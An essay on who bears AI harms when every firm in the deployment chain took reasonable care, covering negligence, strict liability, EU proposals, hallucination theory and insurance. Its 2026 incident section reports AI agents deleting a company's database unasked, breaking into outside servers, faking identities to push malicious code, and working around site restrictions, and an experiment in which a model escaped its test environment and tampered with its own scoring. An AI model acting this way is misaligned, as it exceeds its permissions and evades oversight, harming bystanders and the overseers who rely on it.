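# Who Bears AI Harms That No Party in the Deployment Chain Controls

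## The deployment chain and the basic rules of accident liability

Accident liability is the part of private law that courts use to decide who pays when one person's activity injures another or damages their property. In most accidents, only a few parties could be liable, such as the driver, the surgeon, or the factory that made the ladder. AI systems increase that number because several firms usually shape a system's behaviour before it reaches anyone it could hurt. AI systems may also cause accidents in which a court would find none of those firms careless.

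The deployment chain usually starts with a general-purpose model, which can write, answer questions and operate software across many subjects. Companies often adapt such models to particular applications, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The chain consists of the developer, which trains the model; the integrator, which builds a product on it; and the deployer, which uses the product with its own customers or staff. One company can hold more than one role. For example, a bank that builds its own assistant on someone else's model is both integrator and deployer.

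### One product, from the model to the customer

Suppose a company that services gas boilers wants an AI agent to answer its customers' messages. It buys the agent from a software firm, which rents the underlying model from a developer. Each message goes to the developer's servers, and the developer charges a small fee for the reply. The agent consults the boiler manuals, books engineers' visits and tells customers what to do until the engineer arrives.

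| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its training data and test results; the messages passing through its servers, if its privacy terms allow | The model itself, for all its clients at once |
| Integrator | Its own instructions to the model; the links to manuals and bookings; logs of the agent's actions | The instructions, the filters, the choice of model |
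| Deployer | Its customers' conversations and complaints; the boilers in their homes | The manuals it supplies; which questions go to a person; whether the agent runs at all |

The developer knows nothing about this boiler, and the boiler company, which knows it well, cannot inspect the model's inner workings. The software firm can run ten thousand trial conversations and still not know how the agent will reply to a customer who describes the fault in words that no trial included. If the developer replaces the model with a newer version, the agent may behave differently even though neither of the other two firms has changed anything.

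If the software firm had downloaded an open model instead of renting one, the developer would not see the conversations and could not fix the firm's copy. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes a chain of this kind, in which a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on one of Meta's Llama models and the chatbot gives out wrong health information. Tran thinks the deploying firm's liability is relatively clear and the foreign developer's is unsettled.

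Suppose a customer writes one evening that his boiler keeps cutting out. The agent tells him to press reset whenever it happens and books an engineer for Monday. But a safety device has been shutting the boiler off because a bird's nest is blocking the flue, and by morning carbon monoxide has reached his bedroom and the flat upstairs.

The customer can sue the boiler company under their contract, although its terms may limit what the company owes him. The neighbour upstairs has no contract with anyone in the chain, never used the agent and had no chance to refuse it. A few legal systems, including Germany's and Austria's, let outsiders rely on a contract they did not sign, but only if they are foreseeably close to the customer, such as family or guests. A neighbour would probably have to rely on tort, the law of wrongs, which does not require the parties to have an agreement. Tran gives a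 real example of a bystander, an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal, though the claim never went ahead.

### What the neighbour has to prove

Her claim would ordinarily rest on negligence, which makes a defendant liable only for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. National laws divide the test differently, but broadly she must show that the defendant owed a duty of care to people in her position, that the defendant breached it, and that the breach caused her damage.

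Her damage poses little difficulty, because every European system compensates bodily injury and harm to physical property. These systems differ much more on pure economic loss, which is financial loss without bodily injury or property damage. If the agent had only talked the customer into a ruinous service plan, whether tort law helped him could depend on the country.

Causation is harder to prove. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), a report by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, which the European Commission set up in 2018 to examine whether existing liability law could cope, compares two smoke detectors that fail to go off. One has visibly bad wiring, while the other has a firmware error that somebody has to pay an expert to find. Searching for the fault in a learned model costs even more and may turn up nothing definite.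 Courts in common-law countries require a probability above one half, while most civil-law courts have traditionally required something close to certainty. The harm may also have several possible causes along the deployment chain, such as an outdated manual, loose instructions from the software firm, or an error by the model itself. When nobody can tell which one operated, some legal systems hold no one liable, but most hold all the possible wrongdoers liable together, so that the victim can collect the whole sum from any of them.

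The remaining issues are duty and breach. Unless a statute specifies the required conduct, a court has to work out afterwards what a prudent firm would have done, and it has little guidance for AI. The Expert Group attributed this to a lack of "well established models of proper functioning".

But suppose the neighbour has the logs and good experts, and can prove exactly what happened. The developer tested its model by the best methods then known. The software firm ran its trials and blocked every kind of dangerous advice it had come across. The boiler company read transcripts each week and routed any mention of gas, headaches or alarms to a person, but the customer had mentioned none of these. The reply was still wrong. Because all three firms took reasonable care, none is liable in negligence, and the neighbour bears her own hospital bills and lost wages. Residual harm is harm that still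 occurs when every party in the chain has taken reasonable care, and most of the argument about AI liability, beyond problems of proof, is about who should bear it.

The Expert Group reached much the same conclusion. It reasoned that if a developer used state-of-the-art knowledge at launch, the system's later decisions may not be traceable to a design flaw. It left open whether releasing or installing such a system could itself count as careless.

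The neighbour may have one other way to get compensation. In many countries, employers are liable for their employees' negligence even if they chose and supervised those employees well. The Expert Group recommended the same liability when a machine does an employee's job. The machine would first be judged by the conduct expected of a human and, once machines do better than people, by the performance of comparable machines. On that approach, the neighbour could win by showing that a competent call handler would have told the customer to switch the boiler off. This would considerably reduce the number of uncompensated victims, but it would not help anyone hurt by a mistake that a competent human would also have made.

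### Liability without carelessness

Strict liability is liability for harm caused, whether or not the party was careless. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) says the claimant has to prove only the damage and a causal link between it and the machine's harmful functioning. The neighbour would need to show only that the agent's advice led to the gas in her flat. From the nineteenth century onwards, European legislators imposed strict liability for railways, motor vehicles, power lines and nuclear plants, which they had decided to permit knowing that some accidents would still happen. In return, they often capped the sums owed, partly to keep the risk insurable.

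Suppose the agent handles a million conversations a year and, even with reasonable care all along the chain, one of them ends in an injury costing €400,000. Under negligence, the injured person bears that loss. Under strict liability, the boiler company bears it and can recover it by charging 40 cents more per conversation. The accident is equally likely under either rule, unless the company responds to liability by finding a further precaution or using the agent less.

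Liability for defective products falls between fault-based and strict liability. The EU's rules date from 1985 and were updated in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Under them, even a careful producer must pay for damage caused by a defective product. The claimant must still prove the defect, and a product is defective only if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The Expert Group could not say whether unpredictable deviations count as defects, so it is unclear whether a model that gives one dangerous answer in a million is defective. Most member states also adopted the development-risk defence, under which a producer escapes liability if the state of knowledge at the time did not allow the defect to be discovered. In a study for the European Parliament, the law professor Andrea Bertolini thinks the 1985 rules reintroduce fault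 even though they are labelled strict (*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, 2025).

### Whose insurance pays

First-party insurance, such as the neighbour's health cover and home policy, pays the policyholder's own losses. Third-party insurance, such as the boiler company's liability policy, pays what the policyholder owes to others. EU law already makes third-party insurance compulsory for motor vehicles, airlines and ships carrying passengers.

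A liability insurer pays only when its client is liable. If everyone was careful, the boiler company owes the neighbour nothing, so its insurer pays her nothing, however large the policy is. Her own insurers would pay regardless of fault, but only for the losses she had insured. If somebody were liable, those insurers would want to recover their money from that party, which is one reason the Expert Group gave for thinking that compulsory insurance cannot replace clear liability rules.

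### What a good answer would achieve

Lawyers and economists judge liability rules by several aims, and people who disagree about AI liability often rank those aims differently. The simplest is compensation, which here means paying the neighbour in full before she has to sell the flat. Another is deterrence, which works if the prospect of paying makes firms more careful or leads them to reconsider using the agent at all.

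Fairness is harder to define. The Expert Group's list of parties who might fairly bear a loss includes those whose objectionable behaviour caused it, those who benefited from the activity and those who controlled the risk. Nobody behaved objectionably in cases of residual harm, so the case for making a firm pay has to rest on benefit or control, and by definition the firm had little control. The group also said that somebody hurt by a machine should not receive less compensation than somebody hurt by a person doing the same job.

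The 40 cents is an example of risk spreading, since a loss that would ruin one household is barely noticeable when divided across a million transactions. Administrative cost covers the lawyers, experts and court time needed to apply a rule before the injured person receives any money, and it can be high enough that she never sues.

These aims conflict. Insurance spreads losses well, but it also weakens the insured firm's incentive to take care, which is why the Expert Group wanted insurance to affect the duty of care as little as possible. Bertolini would put compensation and low litigation costs first. The study finds no evidence that product liability ever raised spending on safety, and attributes such spending to safety regulation and reputation. If that is right, the argument for strict liability rests mostly on compensating victims and spreading losses, and a fund might do both.

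### European proposals since 2017

The European Parliament considered residual harm early, in a robotics resolution it adopted on 16 February 2017 by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions. Parliament observed that existing rules cover harm traceable to a human agent who could have foreseen and avoided it, and that robots able to learn would behave somewhat unpredictably. It suggested compulsory insurance, as for cars, but noted that insurance for robots would have to take account of every potential responsibility in the chain, whereas motor insurance covers drivers' mistakes. It also suggested a compensation fund to pay where no insurance cover existed.

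The resolution also listed options for the Commission to study. Firms that paid into a fund might get limited liability in return. They might pay once, when a robot went on sale, or throughout its life. In the long run, the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused. The same day, Nicolas Jeanmart of the insurers' trade body Insurance Europe objected to a blanket compulsory scheme (EUbusiness, *Concerns raised over European Parliament robotics report*, 2017).

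The Expert Group was more cautious two years later. It favoured strict liability for technology that operates in non-private places and may typically cause significant harm. Where a "frontend" operator decides on the use and a "backend" operator keeps defining the features, liability would fall on whichever has more control over the risk. A customer-service agent would probably fall outside this category, leaving the boiler company with duties to choose, monitor and maintain it properly, plus whatever followed from the comparison with an employee. The group warned against automatic compulsory insurance, since insurers may refuse to cover a risk they have no experience of, and the requirement would then work as a ban. Its main compensation fund was for people who hold a valid claim and cannot collect on it, which is no use to a neighbour who has no claim. It also considered legal personality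 for machines unnecessary. (The key findings of Bertolini's study credit the 2019 experts with proposing electronic personhood. That is a slip.)

Parliament tried again in October 2020, asking for strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk systems. The Commission responded on 28 September 2022 with a much milder proposal, the AI Liability Directive. According to the European Parliament's timeline of the file, *AI liability directive*, it would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and apply a rebuttable presumption of causality. Both measures would have helped a victim facing a careless defendant that kept its logs secret. But the directive built on national fault rules, so a firm that could show it had taken reasonable care would still have owed nothing. The proposal therefore hardly addressed residual harm.

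In any case, the Commission put the proposed directive on a list of planned withdrawals in February 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", as Euronews (2025) reported. This came just after US Vice President JD Vance had criticised European AI regulation in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says American pressure may have contributed, but notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor. The European Commission's formal notice, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025), followed on 6 October. Bertolini, writing in July, feared that member states would now each make their own rules, but thought adopting the directive unchanged would be worse than dropping it. The study's preferred option was strict liability for high-risk systems, placed on a single operator.

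By then the EU had turned to the AI Act, which sets duties that firms must meet in advance but no common rules on compensation. Whether that is enough is again disputed, partly because AI agents reached outside organisations during testing in 2026. In a parliamentary debate on 22 October 2026, Socialists and Greens demanded new liability legislation, while Arba Kokalari, for the centre-right, answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook (Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed national governments for the directive's failure and pointed to the AI Act and the revised product liability rules, according to Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act for Parliament, had countered this argument a few days earlier,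 saying that a fine can punish the company without compensating the victim.

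## When an AI harm is beyond every party's control

In the boiler example, three firms took care and the neighbour was still hospitalised. At least four different conditions may apply in a case like hers: nobody could have prevented the harm at reasonable cost, nobody could have foreseen it, nobody can trace it to a particular party, or the party that owes the money cannot pay. People usually fail to distinguish these conditions when they say that the harm was nobody's fault, that AI is unpredictable, or that responsibility gets lost between the companies. A scheme that works well for one condition can be useless for another.

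### Four conditions, one at a time

Suppose a hospital uses a model to translate discharge instructions. The developer has published the error rate, so everyone involved knows that about one sheet in five million will contain a dangerous mistake. The model drops the word "not" from a sentence about painkillers, and a patient's liver fails. The hospital can trace the error in its logs and can easily afford the damages. But the only precaution left was to have a human translator check every sheet, which at $20 a sheet would cost about $100 million for each dangerous mistake caught. So the hospital could foresee, trace and pay for this harm, but nobody could have prevented it at reasonable cost.

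Suppose a care home uses an agent to plan meals, and the agent puts an ordinary vegetable in the meals of a resident who is taking a newly approved medicine. The combination damages her kidneys, and no doctor has ever reported the interaction. One more line in the agent's instructions would have prevented the injury at no cost, but nobody knew to write it. The development-risk defence exists for cases like this one. The harm is beyond the parties' control only until a journal reports the first case. After that, a firm that leaves the line out is careless.

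Courts judge care by what people could have known at the time, so the first resident's injury is residual harm too. But harm can be residual even when people foresee it. Everyone at the hospital knew that a bad translation would eventually injure somebody. They didn't know whom, and although they knew the rate, they had no affordable way to prevent the injury.

A harm can be impossible to trace to the responsible party even when someone was plainly careless. For example, a standing order for insulin might disappear while a pharmacy's ordering agent is exchanging messages with a wholesaler's sales agent. If one firm skipped a routine test that would have caught the fault, but neither kept logs, the patient who went without insulin could not show which firm was careless. The EU's abandoned AI Liability Directive was meant to address such problems.

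Finally, a two-person start-up sells an agent that pays suppliers' invoices. The start-up does no testing, and the agent irretrievably sends $300 million of its customers' money to the wrong accounts. It is easy to prove that the start-up was at fault and could have foreseen the loss, but it has only $80,000 in the bank. It is judgment-proof, which means it cannot pay the damages it would owe, so the threat of liability does not fully deter it.

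Large developers can pay much more, though not without limit. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts OpenAI's insurance at a reported maximum of roughly $300 million. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own balance sheet, so the size of a developer's policy is a poor guide to what a claimant could collect from it. CSIS points out that AI vendors cap their liability by contract, which pushes losses onto deployers and then consumers. A victim may then have a good claim against a small deployer while the solvent company higher up the chain owes that deployer almost nothing.

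Reformers need to specify which condition they mean. For example, the Expert Group's fund for uncollectable claims would help the start-up's customers but not the hospital patient.

### Misuse, hidden carelessness and missing logs

Three other situations can be mistaken for residual harm. Misuse is the easiest to distinguish. If a criminal directs an agent to break into a bank, there is a wrongdoer, and the bank's difficulty is finding him or recovering money from him. The developer may also have been careless in leaving the agent so easy to misuse, but that is an ordinary question about care.

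A careful firm that had bad luck and a careless firm that had the same accident look the same until someone reads the internal records. The people with access to those records usually work for the firm and have an interest in calling the accident unforeseeable. A claim that an AI harm was beyond anyone's control therefore deserves little weight immediately after the accident. It may deserve more once an outsider has seen the test results, the alerts and the messages between engineers.

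When logs are missing, it is a related mistake to treat a court's failure to identify a careless party as a finding that every party was careful. The insulin patient would lose her case, and so would the hospital patient, but her loss comes from bad record-keeping, which somebody could have fixed cheaply. Counting her case as residual harm would make residual harm look more common than it is and reward firms for keeping no records.

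### Whether developers can eliminate model errors

The hospital example assumes that a translation model will always make some mistakes. Computer scientists have debated that assumption since at least 2024, mostly in terms of "hallucinations", or outputs that are plausible but false.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argued that no language model can avoid them. They treat a model as a program that gives one answer to every possible question, and the truth as a function that gives the correct one. Their proof uses a method that mathematicians call diagonalisation:

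1. List all the models, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate entry.
2. Number all the questions, and write every model's answers in a table.
3. Define the truth so that on question 1 it differs from model 1's answer, on question 2 from model 2's answer, and so on down the diagonal.

Every model on the list is now wrong at least once, and further training doesn't help, because the further-trained model is already on the list. If the truth on each question n instead differs from the answers of all the first n models, then each model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

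The proof works, but it is hard to draw a conclusion about liability from it. Xu and his colleagues construct their "truth" to contradict the models, so it doesn't follow that a model must be wrong about painkillers or boilers, where the facts don't depend on any model's answers. The theorem also doesn't show how often a model will be wrong on the questions people ask.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem and prove a slightly stronger version of it, but point out that an infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability of coming up. A model that fails on every question longer than a million words fails on infinitely many questions, but nobody will ever ask it one. They prove that a developer with enough good training data, a suitable method and some knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be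 can push the probability of a false output as close to zero as it likes. They conclude that when a real model fails, the data or the algorithm is to blame.

This is only partly reassuring, because the theorem doesn't establish what "enough" data would cost, and reasonable care depends on that cost. Even a failure probability close to zero still hurts people if the number of tasks is large. One failure in ten million comes to a hundred failures over a billion tasks. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that the practical importance of such errors can depend on the field in which people use the model.

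*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces language models' false statements to two stages of training. In the first, a "base model" learns to imitate a large body of text. Generating a valid statement is at least as hard as recognising one, and the researchers use this to show that the share of false outputs is at least about twice the rate at which the same model, used as a classifier, would confuse valid statements with invalid ones. This lower bound holds even if the text contains no errors, provided that the model's probabilities are roughly calibrated, as ordinary training tends to make them.

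A base model is most prone to error on facts that follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday, which nobody can work out from general principles. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

In the second stage, developers refine the base model, partly to make it more truthful. Kalai and colleagues think that the usual tests undermine this effort. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. They propose telling the model how confident it needs to be and penalising mistakes to match. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points. A model that is 80% sure would average 0.8 − (0.2 × 9) = −1 point by answering, so it should abstain.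 At 95%, it would average half a point and should answer.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program that answers from a calculator and a fixed list of answers, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never hallucinates. This weakens the defence that hallucination is unavoidable. Developers have some control over how often their models guess when uncertain, and a developer that tuned its model to score well on a leaderboard, making it less likely to admit doubt, would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care.

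Abstaining has drawbacks, however. A well-calibrated model that answers only when it is at least 90% sure can still be wrong in up to a tenth of its answers. Raising the threshold to 99.9% reduces mistakes but leaves more questions unanswered, and on open-ended questions the model can avoid all mistakes only by never answering. Declining to answer would have been safer for the man with the blocked flue, but it might not be for someone who smells gas and asks whether to open a window. A threshold also helps little when the model is confident but wrong. Kalai and colleagues list questions unlike anything in the training data among the causes of error, and the message about the boiler may have been one of those, since it was worded unlike any trial conversation.

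Another gap between this theory and liability is that some of the theory uses "hallucination" in a technical sense that has little to do with harm. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. An agent can also cause harm without stating anything false, for example by wiping a company's records.

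So a perfect translation model is mathematically possible. Errors remain because each further reduction in the error rate tends to require more data, more checking or more unanswered questions than the last. Eventually the burden of the next reduction outweighs the injuries it would prevent, and a firm that stops there has taken reasonable care. How many injuries remain at that point is an empirical question.

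### Four sets of incidents from 2026

Residual harm is mostly absent from the well-documented AI incidents of 2026, where one might expect to find it if it were common and serious.

In April, an AI coding agent from Cursor took about nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, described 30 hours of chaos, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). There was no attacker, as *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) notes, and nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. The loss seems at first to have come from the model alone.

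Railway, a hosting company, stored the database and later recovered the data. Abdelwahab gives Railway's version of events in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was working on an unrelated problem when it found a digital key that gave access to PocketOS's entire account. A narrower key would have been enough for the work, but Railway's set-up process made the broad one easier to choose. Customers who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but requests sent directly by software had no such window until Railway added one within days of the incident.

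Several parties could therefore have prevented the loss. PocketOS could have used the narrower key, which would have taken a few minutes. Railway could have extended an undo feature it had already built. Cursor could perhaps have made its agent ask before deleting anything, though this would have interrupted its users more often. Railway may also have had a warning. In a thread on its support forum, *Postgress volume lost*, another customer asked for help with data that had gone missing on 13 April, twelve days before Crane's post. A Railway employee replied that direct deletions were immediate and permanent, and quoted the company's documentation. Even if the reply came after the PocketOS loss, Railway had already documented that such deletions were permanent.

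Railway was a supplier outside the deployment chain, not the agent's developer, integrator or deployer. Yet its precaution was perhaps the easiest for any party to take. Anyone who asks only whether the three parties in the chain were careful could miss Railway's carelessness.

In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software for other developers. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could find and exploit security flaws, and had deliberately reduced their safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face had no part in the test, so it was a bystander, much like the neighbour upstairs.

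OpenAI called the incident unprecedented, and the models had reached the internet through a software flaw that was unknown at the time, so for a few weeks it was plausible that nobody could have foreseen the harm. OpenAI then published a technical report, summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). About a month before a security alert on 27 June, an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission. When the alert came, the staff on call let the test continue. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting results by unintended means. Stopping the test in June would have caused some delay, but OpenAI later delayed the release of its Astra model anyway while it reviewed its safety practices. These facts are at least strong evidence of carelessness, which came to light only after five weeks, through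 OpenAI's own disclosure.

In a cybersecurity test the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran seven models a total of 122 times. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

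According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its Mythos 5 model accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, spread over nine of its 43 runs. That is about one run in five, far too often to call a rare slip. AISI openly acknowledged that it had left internet access open on purpose and had nobody watching the runs live. It also acknowledged that it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and that in some runs faulty instructions implied that the challenge had no permitted solution. It had judged the open connection acceptable for earlier, weaker models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. It already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so the precaution was available. But faulty instructions don't fully explain the misbehaviour, since an agent sometimes acted in the same way when it had what it needed to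 solve the task properly. Anthropic, as the developer, had some responsibility for that tendency.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. All four happened in tests built by one outside partner, where someone had mistakenly left an internet connection open. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security, and found nothing else as severe. Four in 481 million, or roughly one in 120 million, is not a rate of harm beyond every party's control, because all four incidents depended on a configuration mistake that somebody could have checked for, and many of the other transcripts gave the model no chance to affect anyone outside.

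On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed a milder group of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had, for instance, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on access to data. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company responded by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations.

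These October cases come closest to residual harm, because preventing them means giving up something useful. A test without the live web is less realistic and may miss the behaviour testers need to see. Some of the cases also arose in the company's internal use of Claude, outside any evaluation, and an agent that cannot use the web is of little use for many kinds of work. But the harm was slight, and Anthropic hasn't shown that less drastic measures than disconnection would have failed.

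An organisation in any of these cases could object that hindsight makes prevention look easy, but the objection is weak here because Railway and AISI were already taking the relevant precaution elsewhere in their own operations, and OpenAI had received an alert. The objection is fair in general, and courts are supposed to allow for it. After an accident, an investigator can nearly always find a cheap step that would have stopped it, but beforehand the firm faced thousands of such steps, and taking all of them would have been expensive.

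The sample is also skewed in a way that probably hides residual harm. Investigators are drawn to dramatic incidents, which tend to require several failures at once. All of these incidents except PocketOS came from testing or from developers' own use. A mistranslated discharge sheet wouldn't make the news, and the hospital might never connect it with the liver failure. So these incidents don't show that residual harm is rare. But in none of them did an outsider check every firm and find them all careful. For now, the belief that such harms exist rests mostly on arithmetic like the hospital's and on long experience with railways, medicines and other technologies that injure some people however careful their owners are.

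### The objection from control over release

A critic might accept everything so far about the hospital and still deny that the injury was beyond the developer's control. The argument goes like this:

1. A developer cannot settle in advance what its model will do in any single task.
2. Through training and testing, it does settle roughly how often the model goes wrong.
3. It decides whether to release the model and to whom, and its prices and limits affect how much people use it.
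4. The error rate multiplied by the number of tasks gives the expected number of injuries, so the developer can predict the total without being able to predict any one injury.
5. Whoever can predict a total, and can raise or lower it at will, controls it.

A developer controls the overall harm its AI system causes even when it can't control each instance, just as a casino controls its yearly takings without controlling any single spin of the wheel. The developer should therefore pay for the harm.

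At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, the Republican senator Josh Hawley said of AI agents that "they’re a product", and that people who make one recklessly should be responsible for the damage, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). His planned bill would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, so it would not reach a developer that had been careful. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, went further at the same hearing and urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Only Ohm's proposal fits the argument from control over release.

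There is good evidence that a developer's training choices can make a large difference to a model's error rate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, it then broke out of its test environment, attacked other simulated systems and tampered with its own scoring. Neither the same model before that training nor several of the company's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

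Doing this properly took a lot of time and staff. In April Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than a tenth of those tasks for repair. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features. After the July incidents it suspended its riskier training tasks for several weeks. Some faulty tasks still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

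But cleaning up training tasks is a form of care. If a month's freeze prevents more harm than it costs, a developer that skips it is negligent, and the victim can claim negligence without the argument from release. The difficult cases arise when the developer has made every improvement worth making and some errors remain. With the error rate fixed at that level, the developer controls only whether to release the model and how widely.

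The critic is describing control over activity level, meaning how much of a risky activity someone carries out, as distinct from how carefully. A railway could prevent every level-crossing death by running no trains, but we don't usually conclude that carelessness caused a death on a well-run line, and courts applying negligence seldom ask whether the company should have run fewer trains. Similarly, the developer could have prevented the harm to the hospital patient by keeping its model off the market, but that would also have deprived the other 4,999,999 patients of a translation.

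That reply seems right that residual harm still exists even though the developer could do less of something. But most of the critic's point still stands. A company that chooses the scale of an activity, profits from it and can forecast the injuries is in a different position from someone struck by lightning. The argument doesn't settle whether the company should pay for those injuries, and control over activity level is one of the main reasons economists give for strict liability.

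Several of the critic's premises are also too broad. Releasing a model can be careless if the developer knows that its errors are likely to do more damage than the model does good, or that it will harm a particular group of users. In that case ordinary negligence may be enough. A developer that publishes an open model decides on its release once and then has little control over how many people run it. Deployers also choose the scale. The boiler company decides how many messages go to the agent, and the hospital could go back to human translators. If control over the amount of activity is a reason to pay, it applies to deployers as well as to the developer.

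Developers can predict the total less reliably before release than after it. To be 95% confident that a model fails in fewer than one task in 10 million, a developer would need about 30 million realistic trials with no failures. Few dangerous tasks can be tested that way. A year after release, if enough injuries have been reported, the rate is much easier to estimate. A careful developer may therefore have only a rough estimate of the toll in the first year but a fairly exact one by the third.

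### A worked example

Using the same invented numbers throughout makes the possible answers easier to compare. Suppose a model performs 1 billion tasks a year for thousands of deployers, and every party in every chain takes reasonable care. Two kinds of accident would still happen.

In one case, the model makes an isolated mistake, like the missing "not" in the discharge sheet. This happens in 1 task in 10 million and causes $200,000 of harm each time. In the other case, a fault in the model itself produces the same mistake for many deployers at once, before anyone notices. An update that passed all the usual tests might introduce such a fault. The chance of this is 1% a year, and the harm is $2 billion, equal to 10,000 injuries of $200,000 each.

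| | Isolated errors | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1 task in 10 million, or 100 a year | 1% chance each year |
| Harm each time | $200,000 | $2 billion |
| Expected harm per year | $20 million | $20 million |
| Expected harm per task | 2 cents | 2 cents |

The expected total is $40 million a year, or 4 cents a task. This is residual harm because a reasonable firm wouldn't pay to prevent it. Even if a person could check every task for only 10 cents and catch every error, the checks would cost $100 million a year to prevent $40 million of harm.

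The two columns have the same average, but the harm varies from year to year very differently. If the isolated errors are independent, there will be between 80 and 120 of them in about 19 years out of 20, and the harm will come to between $16 million and $24 million, which a firm can plan for. The shared fault costs nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $2 billion in the other. The chance of at least one such fault in ten years is a little under 10%, so a developer could easily go a decade without one and come to believe that the true cost of its errors was 2 cents a task.

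The 10,000 injuries from a shared fault are correlated losses, which affect many insured parties at once because they have the same cause. Insurers are wary of such losses. Salangsang cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon who thought the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims arising from one AI provider's error.

The shared fault also raises the problem of payment again. A $300 million policy, the most that OpenAI reportedly has, would cover the isolated errors for 15 years but only 15% of the losses from the shared fault. The developer would have to pay the other $1.7 billion itself, or the victims would not be fully compensated.

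## Why insurers struggle to cover these losses

Firms usually buy insurance against accidents that care cannot prevent. Suppose 10,000 deployers split the worked example's billion tasks equally. Each then has about a 1% chance per year of an isolated error that costs $200,000. If each pays an insurer $2,000, the insurer collects $20 million, which is about what the year's 100 accidents will cost. (It has to charge somewhat more to pay its staff and investors.) The insurer can predict the total cost fairly well even though no deployer can predict whether it will have an accident that year.

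Liability insurers seldom owe anything for residual harm now, but their willingness to cover AI still matters because a careful firm may need an expensive lawsuit to show that it was careful. If a reform makes careful firms pay for residual harm, their insurers will pay much of the cost.

### Berliner's nine criteria

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. Jia, Eling and Wang applied them to generative AI in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (2025), written for the Geneva Association, a think tank whose members are chief executives of insurance companies.

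| Criterion | What an insurer needs | Generative AI, according to Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance, at a rate someone can estimate | Hard to judge where nobody tests the systems methodically |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case the insurer can survive | Fails: faulty AI-written code, for example, could disrupt services on a huge scale |
| Average loss | A moderate cost for the typical claim | Fails: single incidents can be very expensive |
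| Loss frequency | Enough similar losses to learn from | Little data now, but probably enough in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | Customers who know little more about their risk than the insurer does | Fails: insurers struggle to check how a firm manages its AI |
| Adequate premiums | A price that covers the losses and that customers can afford | Small firms may find it too high |
| Acceptable limits | Enough cover to be worth buying | Insurers may offer only low limits |
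| Public policy | Cover that society is willing to accept | Harmful or biased content makes some cover hard to defend |
| Legal permissibility | Law settled enough to write a contract around | Copyright, liability and AI law are all still changing |

CSIS relies heavily on this assessment but reports it inconsistently. It names the three failures correctly in its main discussion but lists loss frequency instead of average loss in its key judgments. Jia and colleagues confirm in the research summary published with their full study that average loss is the one that fails.

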